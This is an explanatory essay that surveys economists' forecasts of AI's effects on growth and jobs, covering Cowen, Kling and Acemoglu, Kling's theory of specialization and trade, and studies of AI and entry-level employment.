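Cowen (2025), in *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*, shares much of Kling's reasoning. He argues that cost disease has already left a large part of the economy in slow, inefficient sectors, many of them run or subsidized by government. He doubts these sectors will adopt AI quickly or use it well, and he expects AI to increase their share of the economy.

Cowen also expects human bottlenecks to matter more as AI improves. Even if AI produces ten times as many good ideas for drugs, the US Food and Drug Administration still has to approve each drug. Other bottlenecks include energy supplies and employees who hate AI.

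Cowen's version of the O-ring model, in which the worst performer limits the whole, comes from basketball. Opponents can keep taking open shots against the weakest defender, however good the other four are. Cowen thinks people will soon be the weakest performers in many workplaces that use AI. A smarter model will then add little, because the people working with it won't be smart enough to use the improvement. As further evidence, he notes that people with higher IQs earn only modestly more.

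This argument applies only while people remain on the team. If a firm can let AI do a whole job alone, people no longer limit output, and it could jump in that profession, as Garicano expects. Cowen allows an exception for specialized calculations that need no human partner. The eventual size of that exception is a main point of disagreement with the explosive-growth forecasters.

Cowen estimates that AI will add half a percentage point to annual growth, a figure he calls "very much a guess". He says compounding will make the world very different in a few decades, but the effect of half a point is moderate. If growth rose from 2 to 2.5 percent, the economy after 30 years would be about 16 percent larger than it would otherwise be.

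Kling also relies on the steadiness of American growth near 2 percent, which he admits he cannot explain. He argues that anyone who can't explain it should distrust forecasts far from 2 percent. Yet in 2000 he had criticized Kurzweil for forecasting a variable from its own past, which is the same kind of reasoning. Steady growth is a reasonable starting point, but without an explanation nobody knows what would end it. Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) suggests that the two camps may disagree more because of such starting beliefs than because of their beliefs about AI.

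There is little sign that Cowen changed his mind in 2026. In February, his blog Marginal Revolution posted the abstract of Jones and Tonetti's paper under the title *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026). The paper's argument resembles Cowen's, but reposting an abstract is weak evidence of what he now believes.

Kling and Cowen agree most closely on the short run. Both find the technology impressive but expect institutions to hold it back. Kling seems more hopeful about the long run, because he sees high potential for AI in health care and education and expects those sectors to improve eventually. Cowen treats slow sectors mainly as a growing share of the economy that pulls down average growth. Of the two, only Cowen has put a figure on the extra growth from AI.

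### Acemoglu's low estimate

Daron Acemoglu, the MIT economist who won the Nobel Prize in economics in 2024, expects a smaller gain from AI over the next decade than Cowen does. *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu 2025, first circulated in 2024) estimated the gain by multiplying the share of tasks that AI would affect by the average saving on each. Writing in Fortune (2024), Acemoglu put that share at about 4.6 percent within a decade. Total factor productivity would rise by no more than 0.66 percent over the ten years, which implies an average saving of about 14 percent per task. He lowered the estimate to less than 0.53 percent because the early experiments had tested AI on tasks that are easy to learn, and some later tasks would be harder.

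Because the method is simple, its result depends on the inputs. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares Acemoglu's paper with one by the economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, who used the same formula with different inputs. They estimated a gain of about 0.7 percentage points a year, more than Acemoglu expected for the whole decade.

In Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), Cowen objected that the gains look small because the paper assumes AI will not do new things. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* disputes the split between easy and hard tasks, arguing that difficulty is a matter of degree and that AI has been moving steadily toward the harder end. That criticism has become stronger as models have improved, though AI's ability to do a hard task does not by itself cut the task's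 cost across the economy.

Acemoglu has barely changed his figures. In June 2026, he still estimated that AI would raise productivity by about 0.55 percent over a decade and that about 5 percent of tasks could be profitably automated (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*). He said huge gains from automation would need "something close to AGI" (artificial general intelligence), which he doubted was near.

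The next month he published an essay, carried in Chinese by Huxiu (2026), that uses speech recognition as a warning. One program was already 95 percent accurate in 1997, but consumers got little from the technology for the next two decades, partly because of company takeovers and compatibility problems. But in an October exchange, collected in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans 2026), he called AI "potentially very important and transformative".

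Kling and Acemoglu could both be right about the next decade, even though Kling puts the odds that AI is a general-purpose technology at 90 percent and Acemoglu estimates that it will affect only a twentieth of tasks. Acemoglu's figures cover ten years, and Kling expects AI's effects to lag. They could still disagree about the decade after that.

### Industries that do not exist yet

Kling objected most clearly to low estimates in a post of October 24, 2026. EconoTimes' *Arnold Kling Questions TAM Calculations for AI’s Economic Effects* (2026) reports that he criticized attempts to measure AI's effect on GDP from its "total addressable market", the spending in existing industries that AI could capture. That method may miss industries that AI makes possible. Kling's example was the change in American homes over the twentieth century.

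The objection also weakens Acemoglu's estimate and Jones's claim that infinite software would be worth 2 percent of GDP, because both start from the way people work and spend today. Jones and Tonetti's model has a related limit, because it contains a fixed set of tasks and treats inventions as new ways of doing them. For example, it treats a GPS-guided tractor as a better way to till the soil. Jones and Tonetti considered letting inventions create new goods and new tasks, but left that for later research because it made the model much more complicated.

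New industries do not guarantee faster growth, however. Indoor plumbing and household appliances spread through American homes during a century when income per person grew about 2 percent a year. For growth to speed up, people also have to want what AI makes possible. The Bennett School of Public Policy complains that almost all economic studies of AI examine how much it will raise productivity, and few examine what people will use the extra productivity for. Kling raised a similar question in 2000, when he doubted that people would keep buying ever-faster computers.

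Kling gave no estimate of his own for AI's effect on GDP, either in August or in the October post. His objection implies that low estimates leave something out, but not how much, so it is unclear whether he expects AI to add more or less than Cowen's half point a year.

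## Which jobs Kling expects AI to change or replace

In a Labor Day post at Econlib (2011), Kling wrote about what would happen to workers if machines could copy almost any kind of work. The argument came from the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, who thought the internet had given people plenty of free stuff but very little income. Kling paraphrased it "without saying that I agree with it".

Kling starts from the idea that people earn money by doing things that others can't easily copy. If a worker in an industrial economy doesn't help build a car, somebody goes without a car. If Kling doesn't write a blog post, nobody loses anything, because someone else will write one and anyone can make unlimited copies of it. In an AI economy, Kling wrote, a car becomes as easy to reproduce as a blog post. Many people would then have "zero marginal product", meaning that an employer who hired them would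 get no extra output. A relatively small group would figure out the new economy and benefit from it. Kling connected this with Robin Hanson's warning that AI would greatly favor people who own capital over people who have only their labor to offer.

The comparison with a blog post goes too far, since even a car built by robots needs steel and energy. If cars became that easy to make, they would also be very cheap to buy. One reader, Costard, asked whether everyone would starve if apples cost nothing to produce. Lower prices would make up for some of the lost wages, but people would still have to pay for land and anything else that stayed scarce.

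### Patterns of specialization and trade

Kling's own theory of unemployment, set out in his book *Specialization and Trade* (2016), is less bleak because it treats job loss mainly as a problem of time. In *Today's Elites*, he gave the book's main point as the "overwhelming complexity of specialization in a modern economy".

Almost everyone does one narrow job and buys nearly everything they need from strangers. A baker depends on farmers, truckers and oven makers, and on customers who earn their money in other jobs. Kling calls this arrangement a pattern of specialization and trade, and it lasts only while it is profitable. When a new technology makes a pattern unprofitable, people lose their jobs, and nobody knows what they should do instead. Entrepreneurs have to find out by starting businesses, many of which fail. The workers stay unemployed until somebody finds a new pattern that includes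 them.

Standard theory usually leaves out this search. In an example from *The Robots, AI, and Unemployment Anti-FAQ*, a hot dog takes two units of labor and a bun takes one, so 30 units of labor make ten of each. If automation halves the labor in a hot dog, 30 units can make 15 of each. Five units of labor move from hot dogs to buns, and everyone has more to eat. Kling's theory is about the period after hot dog makers lose their jobs and before anyone opens another bakery.

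Technology replaced telephone switchboard operators outright, as Conversable Economist's *Can AI Tools Be Pro-Worker* (2026) points out. Operating a switchboard was one of the most common jobs for young American women in the early twentieth century. Between 1920 and 1940, AT&T installed mechanical switches in more than half of the US telephone network, one city at a time. The economists James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross compared cities that switched at different times. They found that young women who came of age after the change were about as likely to have a job as before, because offices hired more secretaries and restaurants hired more staff. But women who were operators when the switches arrived were more likely to be in lower-paid work or not working at all ten years later.

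In Kling's theory, unemployment depends on how fast technology breaks patterns of specialization and trade and how fast entrepreneurs find new ones. If technology eliminated 1 percent of jobs a year and each displaced worker waited a year for another, about 1 percent of workers would be out of work for this reason at any time. If it eliminated 5 percent a year and the wait was two years, the figure would be 10 percent. The wait would probably get longer as the pace increased, because entrepreneurs would have more people to place and their new businesses might become obsolete before they paid off.

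Keynes defined technological unemployment in much the same way, as the unemployment that results when people find ways to save labor faster than they find new uses for it. Kling added the quotation to his Labor Day post and agreed with a reader that it fit his own theory.

Kling expects AI to spread slowly, which would give entrepreneurs more time, but he has also warned against assuming that a slow pace will last. In October 2011, Hanson argued that computers' economic effects were growing only steadily, even if computers themselves were improving exponentially. Kling replied "Maybe" at Econlib (2011) and pointed out that an S-curve, which starts slowly, steepens and then levels off, can look like a straight line for a long time near the bottom. If AI follows such a curve, low unemployment in the early years is weak evidence about what will happen when the curve steepens.

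### Programmers

Kling's clearest statement about an occupation is in *AI and Software Productivity* (September 6, 2025), which responds to a veteran developer named Judge. Judge had tested AI on his own work by estimating how long each task would take by hand, then flipping a coin to decide whether to use AI. After six weeks, he couldn't tell whether AI was speeding him up or slowing him down. He also wondered why there was no flood of new apps if AI had made so many developers more productive.

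Kling expected AI to replace many ordinary programmers because it could do their work well enough. He wasn't surprised that AI didn't help Judge much, since he guessed that Judge was in the 98th percentile of developers. But even if Claude was only in the 40th percentile, Kling wrote, "That still makes a lot of software developers obsolete!" He guessed that American managers no longer found the median coder in Bangalore attractive. The 40th percentile was only a supposition, and coding models have improved a great deal since then.

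Kling used Claude to build a website called The Social Code in a couple of weeks, which he thought would have taken him years alone. Before that, the most advanced programming tool he had used recently was Notepad. He never edited the code because he was afraid of making it worse. A reader who had been programming since 1968 said AI could make Kling a programmer, though it couldn't improve the reader's own programming.

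Kling's response to the missing apps was that the world doesn't necessarily need more of them. He said it needs better education and cheaper health care, and he doubted that investors would earn much of a return on AI if it doesn't improve those sectors.

A professor named Jain, who teaches a database course at Berkeley, had complained that students who let AI do their assignments were cheating themselves. In *Will Computer Science become useless knowledge?* (October 1, 2025), Kling compared this complaint to insisting that everyone learn to drive a horse and buggy. He wouldn't rule out a scenario in which computer science becomes useless to the vast majority of software engineers and the supposed cheaters are better qualified for the job.

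A software engineer with three years' experience disagreed in the comments. He said that people can write software without computer science, but that they write worse software, earn less and can't tell when the AI has made a subtle mistake. He expected them to be among the first people AI would replace.

### Teachers

Long before chatbots, Kling discussed computers and teaching in an exchange that appears in Bet On It's *Arnold on the Current State of Computers in Education*. He said computers have a comparative advantage in repetition, distribution and retrieving information, and people have one in interpersonal skills. He noted that the internet had put record stores out of business, but not composers and musicians. The economist Bryan Caplan was unconvinced. He asked whether most professors weren't more like the record stores' employees if online courses let every student learn from the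 best teachers in the world.

In the summer of 2026, Kling's *Beyond Language Models* gave a broader reason to doubt that AI alone will transform schools. It divided the world into digital, physical and social realms, each more complex than the one before. Kling thought language models had mastered only the digital realm. In this scheme, cancer is a physical problem and perhaps also a social one, and education is a social problem. His example was Alpha School, a private school where students learn with AI tools but motivating them also matters a great deal. He doubted that "genuine artificial intelligence is close at hand".

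One reader replied that few teachers are good at motivating students, and that AI could do it more consistently. Kling has been trying out the technology himself, and in the first half of 2026 he posted updates on an AI teaching assistant and an AI tutor. In his essay on the three realms and his posts on programming, he doesn't say whether AI will replace teachers, and he reaches no conclusion about doctors, managers or writers.

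### The employment gap for young workers

On August 21, 2026, Kling quoted a new study by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen without giving his own view of it. They found no "widespread, economy-wide job displacement associated with AI". But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in occupations with high AI exposure, where AI could do or speed up a large share of the tasks, was about 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with employment in less exposed occupations.

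The same three economists had made this kind of comparison in a 2025 paper, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, using records from the payroll company ADP. Public surveys include too few young people in each occupation to give reliable answers. Chandar (2025), in *AI and Labor Markets*, describes how they tested other explanations. They left out technology firms, computer jobs and jobs that people can do remotely, and the pattern remained. So it probably wasn't just a correction after tech companies overhired, or a result of outsourcing. They also compared jobs within the same firm, since a bad year for the firm should affect hiring in all of them. Entry-level hiring in exposed jobs still fell 13 percent relative to other jobs, and only after language models had spread. They found no statistically significant effect on older workers.

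Employment fell for young workers in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks, but not in those where they mostly use it to help with their own work. Software development was among the occupations where it fell. This fits Kling's view that AI replaces ordinary programmers, if employers see beginners as closer to Claude's level than to Judge's. But the data come from US payroll records, so they can't be used to test his guess about coders in Bangalore.

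The 19 percent gap also doesn't show how many young people are waiting for a new pattern of specialization and trade and how many have already found one. Suppose there are 100 young people in exposed jobs and 100 in other jobs. If ten move from the first group to the second, the exposed jobs have 90 workers and the others have 110. That is a gap of 18 percent, even though everyone is still working.

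It also doesn't prove that AI was the cause. Chandar says the 2025 paper changed his mind about young workers, but he notes that it was observational and that an experiment would be better. For example, an AI company could offer discounts to randomly chosen firms and see whether those firms hired differently.

In Denmark, however, firms that had adopted AI hired as many entry-level workers as firms that hadn't, according to the September 2025 version of a study by the economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard. They surveyed workers about whether their employers encouraged them to use AI, and matched the answers to official data on firms. Chandar suggests that the difference from US results may come from Danish institutions, how each study measures adoption, or the statistical methods. Encouragement is a loose measure of adoption, since a firm can tell its staff to try a chatbot without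 changing how the firm operates. But a US study that found large declines at firms adopting AI also has a weakness, because those firms already differed somewhat from the others before they adopted it.

### If AI learns the new jobs too

Many economists worry less about the jobs AI is taking now than about what it could do within a decade. According to the Cato Institute's *AI Must We Act Now*, hundreds of economists, AI researchers and technology industry figures, including Tyler Cowen, have signed a statement that AI could bring "untold riches" but also large-scale job displacement.

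AI might take even the new kinds of work that displaced people are usually expected to find. The mechanical switches that replaced telephone operators couldn't do the secretarial work that operators moved into. Tawil notes in a paper for the Carnegie Endowment that 60 percent of jobs in 2018 were in professions that didn't exist in 1940. But some researchers expect AI systems that could act as "drop-in remote workers", able to take over a wide range of jobs without a firm having to redesign each one. This is a serious problem for Kling's theory, because an entrepreneur could discover a profitable new pattern and fill the new jobs with AI from the first day, leaving the displaced people out of work.

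Economists often reply with comparative advantage, the principle that people gain by specializing in the work for which they give up the least. Suppose an hour of AI time can produce either 100 contract reviews or 10 lessons, and an hour of a person's time can produce either 2 reviews or 1 lesson. The AI is better at both, but each lesson it produces means 10 fewer reviews, while each lesson from the person means only 2 fewer. As long as AI time is scarce, it makes sense to use it for contracts and let the person teach.

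Asymptosis' *Are Machines Replacing Humans?* quotes Hanson's related point that tasks complement each other, so when machines get better at some tasks, the rest become more valuable. That helps workers as long as machines can't do some important tasks cheaply. Those tasks are the weak links in Jones's account.

Comparative advantage guarantees that people will have something useful to do, but not that they can live on the pay. If an hour of AI time costs $500, a lesson from the AI costs $50, and the teacher can earn up to $50 an hour. If AI time falls to $5 an hour, the AI's lesson costs 50 cents. The teacher still has a comparative advantage in teaching, but can charge no more than 50 cents unless parents will pay extra for a human.

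In 2011, readers of Kling's Labor Day post disagreed about whether AI threatened workers. Evan pointed out that population growth hadn't caused unemployment, and asked why adding silicon workers should be any different. Another reader, Vladimir, had written the day before that AI would push the price of human labor far below the cost of keeping a person alive. Population growth doesn't do that, because the new workers have to eat too.

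Caplan's version, an exam question for his graduate students, shows that ownership also matters. In *Bryan Caplan on the economics of Star Trek replicators* (Utopia, You Are Standing In It), someone patents an AI that is a perfect substitute for human labor and costs nothing to copy. Wages fall while the patent lasts, but not to zero, because the owner limits supply to keep the price up. Once the patent expires, anyone can make copies, so limited supply no longer holds wages up.

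Automation has already lowered some wages without eliminating the work. *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) compares two clerical jobs that computers changed. Accounting work became more specialized, so fewer people could do it, and accounting clerks' wages rose 39 percent while their employment fell 32 percent. Inventory work became easier to enter, and inventory clerks' wages fell 13 percent while their employment grew 175 percent.

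Kling's posts suggest two possible outcomes for programmers. AI could replace ordinary coders and leave the hardest work to people like Judge, in which case programmers will resemble the accounting clerks. Or it could let people without computer science degrees build software, as Kling did, and there may then be many more programmers earning less. That second outcome would look good in employment figures because they don't measure pay.

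Such a decline in pay can last a long time. An article in National Affairs predicts no mass unemployment and a net benefit for typical workers, but the same writer warns economists in National Review's *Don't Slow the Clock* against dismissing the disruption. Many historians believe that living standards for the British working class didn't improve for decades after the Industrial Revolution began, and wages fell dramatically in some of the jobs that survived it.
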